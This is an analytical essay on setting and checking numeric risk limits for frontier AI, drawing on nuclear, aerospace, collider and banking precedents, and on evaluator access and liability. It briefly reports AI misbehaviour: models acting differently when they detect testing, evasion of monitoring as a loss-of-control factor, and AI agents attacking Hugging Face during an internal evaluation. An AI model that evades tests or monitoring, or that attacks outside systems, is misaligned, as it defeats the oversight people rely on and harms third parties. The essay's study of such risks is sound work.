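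| Step in converting B's limit to A's terms | Permitted risk |
|---|---|
| As published | 1 in 10,000 |
| From three months to a year | 1 in 2,500 |
| From one model to all five | 1 in 500 |
| From competitors' products to a world without AI | 1 in 100 |

Company B allows about a hundred times as much risk as Company A. A customer or journalist who compared only the headline figures would think the two companies were equally careful.

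Real limits can cause similar confusion. US regulators once had three limits of 30 in a million for rocket launches, one each for debris, toxic releases and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A reader who missed the change in scope would think the permitted risk had more than tripled, when the total had risen by only about a tenth.

Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the US nuclear regulator uses a figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core. The UK nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for a member of the public. The two risks are not equivalent, because a damaged core doesn't necessarily kill anyone.

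Such differences matter little among nuclear operators within one country because, as Behrens and Özcan note, they all follow the same national requirements. AI developers write their own, so to make their numbers comparable, a regulator or industry body would have to specify the same harm, period, set of models and baseline for every company, or at least require each company to state its own beside its figure.

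## Can a limit on an unprecedented catastrophe be checked?

Even a precise limit is useful only if someone can check whether a developer has met it. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks describe, so a developer that promises to keep the yearly chance below one in a million cannot use past cases to show that it has done so. It can test the system until the lack of failures is convincing evidence, or argue from what it knows about the system and the people who might misuse it.

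### What a clean record can show

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1%, while checking a limit of one in a million a year requires about three million system-years without a failure.

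Checking aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would take three billion flight-hours without a failure. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years to log them. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software. They also rejected the approach of running several separately written programs side by side and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

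In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If an observer starts with no view about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). For that observer, a program that has run for a year without failing has a 50% chance of running through a second year. To be 99.9999% sure of the next year, the observer would need about a million failure-free years. Evidence of good design and careful development helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could close a gap that large.

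These calculations assume that the program and its surroundings stay the same. But AI developers replace their models within months, and the new model differs from the old one in the abilities that make it dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated in November 2025. At the newer rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. An older model's clean record is some evidence about its replacement, but it doesn't count as operating time for the same system.

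Widespread use doesn't solve the problem either. A million copies of a model running for three years provide three million years of evidence only if each copy is a separate trial. If the feared event would affect the whole world, all the copies together provide only one year of evidence per calendar year. The roughly four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 53%.

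### When an argument replaces the test

A developer can instead argue that a catastrophe is unlikely because, for example, the model lacks a necessary skill or the safeguards would stop an attack. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a probability derived this way holds only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

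P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives P(X | A), the risk if its reasoning is right. The second term covers the case where that reasoning is wrong.

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does contain one, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the report is flawed and a catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure were one in a trillion, the total risk would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

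For most reports, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can lie in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, experienced physicists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their theory was adequate, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

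When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the possibility of unknown flaws in the report should raise the overall estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. For middling estimates, such flaws could just as easily make the true risk lower than the report's figure. A more serious objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster. This reply doesn't help AI developers, because their own safety frameworks describe how their models might contribute to mass deaths.

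Tolerances for AI would probably be much looser than one in a billion, which weakens the effect. If the calculated risk is 10%, a one-in-a-million correction makes almost no difference. But arguments about AI are less reliable than arguments in physics. Suppose a developer has a limit of 1% and estimates its risk at 0.1%. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the total risk is about 2.1%, more than twice the limit, even though the developer made its estimate honestly.

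Independent arguments can shrink the second term. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. AI developers would struggle to claim such independence, because tests of a model's abilities and of its safeguards might both fail for the same reason, such as the model behaving differently when it can tell it is being tested.

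### Colliders and the first atomic bomb

Physicists have had to make this kind of argument in public. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space, yet the Moon and stars have survived. From that survival, a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, calculated that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million.

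Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the world's population of about six billion to get 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. A second group of physicists, Busza and colleagues, had derived several bounds from the Moon's survival. Their weakest, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. The CERN panel's leader called this multiplication "absurd", but Busza and colleagues accepted the criticism, withdrew their claim that the bounds were reassuring, and relied on theory instead.

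The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound. Kent stresses that a bound is different from an estimate, and that the evidence was compatible with a true risk of zero. His test for a bound is whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that large. If they would not, they need a tighter bound or a further argument. The same test suits AI developers, who often know only that a risk is below some level.

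Kent also worked out how strict a limit would have to be to match existing policy. UK guidelines on radioactive waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, this gives a limit of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Critics could object that the calculation ignores the benefits of the experiment, and Kent partly agrees. No single argument could show that anyone had met such a strict limit. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk if it were flawed would have to be below one in a trillion.

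Ord and colleagues report that the CERN panel's reasoning took around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to about 0.3%. The collider's safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived, however rare these are. They corrected for this and still arrived at a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the authorities' conclusion held, although they had relied on a faulty argument for it.

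For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, Giddings and Mangano built a better case from a series of arguments, each covering the possibility that the earlier ones were wrong. They argued that any black holes would evaporate. Black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, which would make them detectable in the effects of cosmic rays. If both expectations were wrong, the survival of dense stars showed that any dangerous kind would already have left traces. The published analysis gives no probability of disaster, but Mangano gave one of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure is hardly more informative than one in a billion for anyone deciding whether to switch the machine on, because the chance that the reasoning is wrong is much larger than either.

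Before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end the world. According to an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American bomb project, had decided not to proceed if the chance was greater than three in a million, and calculations then put it slightly lower.

Kent could find no calculation that could have produced the figure. The Los Alamos analysis argued from established physics that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction. It noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way and recommended further work, but did not estimate the risk. Hans Bethe, one of the physicists behind the analysis, said through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.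 If the interview is accurate, Compton compared a clear limit with an unsupported number, and the argument that justified the test gave no estimate that he could have used instead.

### How far experts disagree

Without a record of failures or a calculation, a developer can ask experts. Their answers vary widely, partly because of how the question is worded. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others were asked about the same outcome arising from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first and can't be more probable, so at least part of the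 difference reflects how people answer surveys.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting near-term events) and 80 experts debate such risks for months. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and the debate did little to narrow the gap. With an industry-wide limit of 1% for that risk, AI would have been over the limit by the AI experts' estimate and well under it by the superforecasters'.

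Tegmark and his colleagues named the "Compton constant" after Compton and define it as the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends in humanity losing control of the Earth. In 2025 they put it above 90%, at the other extreme from Compton's own figure. They had run experiments in which weaker AI systems tried to supervise stronger ones in games such as debates. The experiments measure success rates in those games, but the estimate depends mostly on a judgement about what those rates imply for control of the Earth.

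The mathematician Gowers (2026) observes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view in some circles. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal (2026), who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of doom, go further and doubt the whole practice of giving a probability of AI catastrophe. They want people to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims, and think that far-fetched extinction scenarios distract from the harm people could do with AI as a tool. They say they have no special expertise in AI.

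Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty into false precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. For example, an expert's rough estimate of 3% looks like a pass when it is listed next to a limit of 5%.

### What can be checked without a catastrophe

Some people conclude that developers shouldn't use numbers at all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection and compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and when a decision is unavoidable, doing nothing is also an option with its own risks. This is a good reason to estimate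 the risk as well as possible, but a weaker reason to set a binding limit, which requires an estimate good enough to tell whether the limit has been met.

A developer can at least measure some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. If 3,000 attempts to get around a safeguard all fail, the rule from the start of this section puts the success rate of such attempts below 1 in 1,000. But this result applies only to attempts like those tested, and real attackers will look for others. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests are also limited. It allows models 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per task so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

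Developers can also report a range instead of a single figure. Reporting 0.2% to 5% is more honest than reporting 1%, and it shows that the developer can't tell whether the risk is within a 1% limit. The developer then needs a rule for such cases. If it must be confident of staying within the limit, it should compare the limit with the top of the range. Reducing its uncertainty could then bring the top of the range below the limit and allow it to proceed. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach by requiring a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' capability thresholds often lack one.

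Reviewers can check the reasoning behind a risk estimate even when they can't check the total. Kent got a group of physicists to withdraw a claim without doing any new physics. An article in Breakthrough Journal similarly challenges the reasoning in a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute. RAND found that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but that it plausibly could by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The article's objection is that an AI able to commandeer that much industry could presumably build more warheads too. Any reader can assess that objection. But reviewers can mostly only show that an argument fails to support a number, and the absence of objections doesn't prove that the number is right.

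### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

One of SaferAI's nine cyberattack models, in the paper by Murray and colleagues, covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Without AI, the researchers assumed ten criminal groups of a certain skill, each making 200 attacks a year. They estimated the chance of success at every stage, from getting into the network to encrypting the files, and multiplied these to get 6.4% for a whole attack. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery. Then

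10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Even these inputs involved much judgement. Some sources suggested that about 30% of victims pay the ransom, while another put it at 56%, and published averages for the size of a payment differed several-fold. But the researchers could compare part of the result with outside data. If every member of a ransomware gang earned as much as the model implies, criminals would collect about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in 2024.

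To account for AI, the researchers had to estimate how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached took part in their Delphi study, and each had to make 50 estimates for this one scenario. That was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers. A computer then drew values from the estimated ranges 100,000 times and multiplied them.

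With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates gave a most likely loss of $103 million a year and a 90% range from about $9 million to $1.75 billion. The most likely loss is almost the same as without AI, but the average is higher because the range extends much further upwards. With an AI that could solve every task in the two hacking tests the researchers used, the most likely loss was $196 million and the top of the range was $2.9 billion.

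The top of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom, and the choice of panel adds uncertainty. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also occasionally assigned less risk to a more capable AI, which makes little sense when that AI can do everything the other can. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which focuses on evaluating simulated panels, cites an earlier experiment in which language models' ratings of scenarios matched people's only moderately well.

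These results are also in the wrong form for a numeric tolerance. The range describes how unsure the experts are about average yearly losses, so it doesn't imply a 5% chance of losing more than $1.75 billion in any given year. A tolerance like those Campos and colleagues propose, such as a chance below 1% a year of $500 million in damage, needs a separate estimate of how often losses far exceed the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme attacks may account for much of the harm and that their method captures them poorly. The models also leave out improvements in defences and wholly new kinds of attack.

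The commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* who preferred asking experts directly for the yearly risk saw a danger in such omissions. Experts who agree on narrow questions may still disagree about the total because they have different views of how the steps fit together. They might differ, for instance, on whether criminals would attack far more often once attacks became profitable, or whether governments would intervene. Asking only the narrow questions hides this disagreement inside a model the organisers chose. SaferAI's team replied that narrow questions keep the experts on the same scenario, whereas a single broad question lets each imagine a different one. It agreed that the models were too static, and it hopes to use broad estimates to calibrate the narrow ones.

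Anterola, Ball and colleagues (July 2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied SaferAI's approach to several companies' thresholds to express them in a common unit, the extra harm per year that a company's rule would permit. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They chose the remaining values themselves, including attack volumes and success rates, and described them as illustrative.

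The size of that baseline limits what anyone could verify. California's SB-53 counts damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. An incident of that size would be easy to notice, although investigators might struggle to show that it would not have happened without AI. But if AI added $1 billion a year through thousands of small attacks, total cybercrime losses would rise by 0.2%, which no survey could detect.

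### Biological attacks and loss of control

Cybercrime is the easiest case. When Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold, though the attempt was useful for listing what evidence was missing. For AI systems that automate AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed a threshold based on whether a model speeds up progress beyond the existing trend.

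Loss of control is harder still to assess, because there is no historical record of it and no criminal whose methods researchers could break into steps. SaferAI's team wrote on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that it was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to this risk. Another proposal, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), divides the danger into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring, and breaks these into 13 testable aspects. Its premise is that existing warning signs concern isolated failures and that nobody knows how to combine them into an overall measure of risk.

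The framework's developers think its results suggest that loss of control is predictable. An AI company could use such tests to notice that a new model scores worse than the last one. But to convert the scores into a yearly probability, researchers would need to know, before the first serious case, how often systems with similar scores have escaped human control.

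## Would developers bend their estimates to fit the limit?

When nobody can check a risk estimate against experience, it matters a lot who makes it and what answer they need. If a developer estimates a 2.4% yearly risk of a major cyberattack and has no numeric limit, it can argue that the risk is acceptable. Under a binding limit of 1%, it can't make that argument, and the easiest way to comply is usually to lower the estimate.

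That may also be easy. Suppose the developer got its 2.4% by multiplying the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes in a year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Lowering each input by 30% would cut the estimate to about 0.8%. The human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' cyberattack study differed by more than 30% on some inputs, so few reviewers would call such a change unreasonable.

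An analyst who enters the lower inputs while believing the higher ones is deliberately manipulating the estimate. It is probably more common for analysts to believe what they write, but to search hard for mistakes only when a result is unwelcome. Their judgement is then motivated but not dishonest. A company can also choose the method that puts it under the limit when experts would defend several. Punishment deters people who know they are lying, but it has much less effect on analysts who have convinced themselves, or on a company that can cite a textbook for every choice.

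### Managers and engineers at NASA

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

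NASA had evidence against the low figure. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that mature rockets might fail 1 time in 50 and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. With people on board, they argued, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials seem to have used a requirement as an estimate.

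He found the same spread for the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about one loss per 68 missions. If the true chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

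The NASA case shows that an organisation with a schedule to keep can distort its estimates even when its managers aren't trying to get under a binding numeric limit. It therefore doesn't show that limits distort estimates. Feynman left open whether the managers were deceiving others or themselves. He wrote that they exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for whatever purpose", and elsewhere that officials had "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the damage to the rubber seals that later failed on Challenger.

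### A new risk model at JPMorgan

Traders at JPMorgan had a numeric limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a set of trades should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash, had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

In January 2012 the office went over its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own, according to the US Senate subcommittee that later investigated. The bank temporarily raised the overall limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new value-at-risk model, which cut its measured risk by about half. The positions were no smaller, and the traders added to them over the next two months.

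The office had a respectable reason for the change, since its staff thought the old model exaggerated the risk, and the bank's reviewers approved the new one. But JPMorgan's own task force later found that a spreadsheet behind the new model mistakenly divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, market swings looked about half as large as they were. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) puts the trading losses at about $6.2 billion.

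The spreadsheet mistake, which halved the measured risk, may well have been an accident. But the traders would have had good reason to look for a mistake that doubled it.

### What sixteen banks reported

JPMorgan's trades are a single case, remembered because they went so badly, so they can't show how common the problem is. Begley and colleagues looked for the problem across the banking industry. International rules require banks to hold capital in proportion to the value-at-risk of their trades, and let them calculate that figure with their own models. A bank that reports a lower figure can hold less capital, which helps most when it is short of capital.

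The researchers collected reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, which gave them 497 quarterly observations. For each one, they counted the "exceptions", the days on which the bank lost more than its reported value-at-risk. At the 99% level, a bank should average one exception per 100 trading days, or about 0.63 a quarter. This rate should be the same however much risk a bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk. More exceptions than expected are therefore a sign that the reported risk was too low.

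Over the whole period, the banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, slightly fewer than expected. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, bringing its total to about three times the average. The calculation allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank at once. The relationship was strongest when the financial system was under stress.

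Another explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis of 2007–2009, so they lost capital and their models failed at the same time. Begley and colleagues tested this using a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year stays in a "green" zone, and a fifth brings closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. A bank just below the threshold has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a bank just above it already faces many of these consequences. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A model's quality is unlikely to change sharply between the fourth and fifth exceptions. Exceptions cluster in turbulent markets, which might explain some of the gap, but the link with capital remained when the researchers controlled for each bank's earlier exceptions.

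Developers could bend their estimates without lying, by choosing methods and assumptions that produce lower numbers. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that the risk banks report differs systematically with the simulation method they choose, the holding period they assume and the amount of past data they use. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. AI developers would have far more freedom in choosing their assumptions, because they have no daily record of prices and losses to check them against.

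### Does avoiding numbers avoid the problem?

NASA relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities for crewed flights, and its safety criteria slackened anyway. Feynman traced this in the rules for the engines' turbine blades. The original rule required two sample engines to have run without failure for twice as long as the engine NASA wanted to certify. NASA first applied the rule to separate components instead of whole engines. It then dropped the factor of two and let blades run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks in a set of blades after exactly that long. Finally, some argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke completely, which meant that no engine had failed.

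AI developers have changed their rules too. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces the broader clause, which requires only that a competitor lack equivalent safeguards, to October 2024. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, promising to announce any change publicly and to stay more protective than the competitor. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its safety measures might depend on whether others did. It removed that line seven months later but kept a narrower provision for security. Of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six that referred to competitors' models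 in this way, though Microsoft and Amazon did so only indirectly.

Such clauses assume that matching a careless competitor adds little risk. A developer can't easily confirm this, because it would have to judge the other model's capabilities and safeguards. Overestimating the danger from the competitor would also save the developer money. Some harms grow with the number of users, so if a second company with as many users drops a safeguard, twice as many people may be using an unprotected model. Williams and colleagues warn that one company's defection could lead several others to lower their safeguards at once.

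GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's original policy also committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. It said the revision kept what had worked and added measures for transparency and accountability. Some later changes tightened outside scrutiny. For example, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has had the power to approve the external reviewers of the company's risk reports.

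Developers don't always resolve doubts in their own favour. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards before it had established whether the model needed them. But there is no reason in the record to think that a company avoids the pressure to reach a convenient answer by not using probabilities. The pressure then affects how the company words its policy and how it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

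Outsiders can at least see changes of wording. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Williams and colleagues could compare developers' policies clause by clause. An analyst who changes an assumption in a spreadsheet leaves no public trace. If a developer adopted a numeric limit but kept its estimates private, its promise could look firmer than the current ones and be easier to evade.

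### Checks on the people who estimate

A developer could divide the estimate among groups who don't see the combined result. One group would estimate how many attackers there are and another how often they succeed, and neither would know how close the result was to the limit, so they couldn't adjust an input by just enough to pass. This works even for a catastrophe that never recurs, because it doesn't depend on comparing the estimate with an outcome. But the protection is far from complete. Employees know that their company prefers low numbers, and if three groups each lower their figure by 20%, the product of the three falls by almost half. Splitting the inputs also doesn't constrain whoever designs the formula, and JPMorgan's mistake was in its formula.

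Outside estimators have less reason to want a low number if they don't share the developer's interests. Rocketdyne was outside NASA, but it had built the engines, and its estimate was 1/33 of the one from NASA's engineers at Marshall. The independent consultant gave the highest estimate, which may have been too pessimistic, since no shuttle was ever lost to a main engine failure. Even independent estimators know little about unprecedented events, so their estimates can be far off. Getting several outside estimates at least shows how widely they disagree.

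Bank regulators use penalties. Under the rules that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank's capital requirement is a multiple of its reported value-at-risk, and the multiple rises from 3 to 4 as the year's exceptions go from four to ten. Suppose a bank reports 75% of its true value-at-risk. If its losses follow a normal distribution, it should have about ten exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, enough for the highest multiple. Its requirement is then

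4 × 0.75 = 3 times its true value-at-risk,

which is what an honest bank pays from the start. Leaving aside the extra scrutiny, the heaviest penalty only brings the bank back to the honest level, after months in which it held less capital. If markets stay calm, the bank may never pay at all.

Even a much harsher penalty of this kind would fail for a catastrophe that has never happened. If a developer estimates the yearly risk at 0.1% when it is really 5%, there is still a 95% chance that the year passes without a disaster, and nobody can then prove the estimate wrong. By the 3/n rule, confirming 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. If the disaster does happen, the developer may be unable to pay the penalty, or nobody may be left to collect it. Penalties could work for predictions that a regulator can check often, such as how many attempts to get around a safeguard will succeed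 next month. If a developer repeatedly underestimates those numbers, people have reason to distrust its estimate of the total risk.

An auditor can find errors in an estimate before the outcome is known. JPMorgan's task force found the spreadsheet mistake after the losses, but a careful reviewer could have found it on the first day. An auditor could also require a developer to commit to a method before testing a model, much as advocates of limits want it to commit to a limit. If the developer later wanted to change methods, it would have to publish the results of both for a while. At JPMorgan, one result would have been about double the other. Audits are therefore among the better checks on estimates for events that never recur. They can reveal bad arithmetic, missing evidence and convenient changes of method, but they can't establish that the total is right.

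### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Earlier evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo Research is a candidate for this work, so it has a stake in the argument, but the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which began in an internal evaluation, supports it.

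Embedded evaluators could also see how a company arrives at a risk estimate. If the company tried two methods that gave results above the limit before settling on a third, an evaluator who sat in on the work may know this, even if the final report describes only the third. This would help with rare catastrophes for the same reason that audits do. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research proposes that evaluators verify or refute specific safety claims and report publicly. It warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

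How much outside evaluators may publish has already caused disputes. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over a report's full text. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the non-profit METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

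Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But it named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

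Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

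A regulator could go further and apply the limit to an outside evaluator's estimate instead of the developer's. The developer's analysts would then have little reason to understate the risk, but the company would still benefit greatly from finding a lenient evaluator. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to appoint the evaluator and control its pay. As of autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators.

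## Does liability law punish a company for writing the number down?

An honest estimate that outsiders have checked may still alarm a developer's lawyers. After a disaster, the victims can demand the company's records, and a document estimating the probability of mass death would be among the first things they showed a jury. The lawyers fear that a company that studies a risk and goes ahead will pay more in damages than one that never studied it.

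In an American product liability case, plaintiffs can use a written estimate to argue that the harm was foreseeable, that the company was negligent, or that it should pay punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation as punishment. A company that estimated the chance of an accident can hardly claim that the accident was unforeseeable. The arguments for negligence and punitive damages depend on what the company did with its estimate.

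### The negligence formula

The best-known test of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. As *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* explains, he compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

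B < PL.

He concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. According to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law cited in *Reasonable Precaution*, courts in a large majority of jurisdictions accept this kind of balancing.

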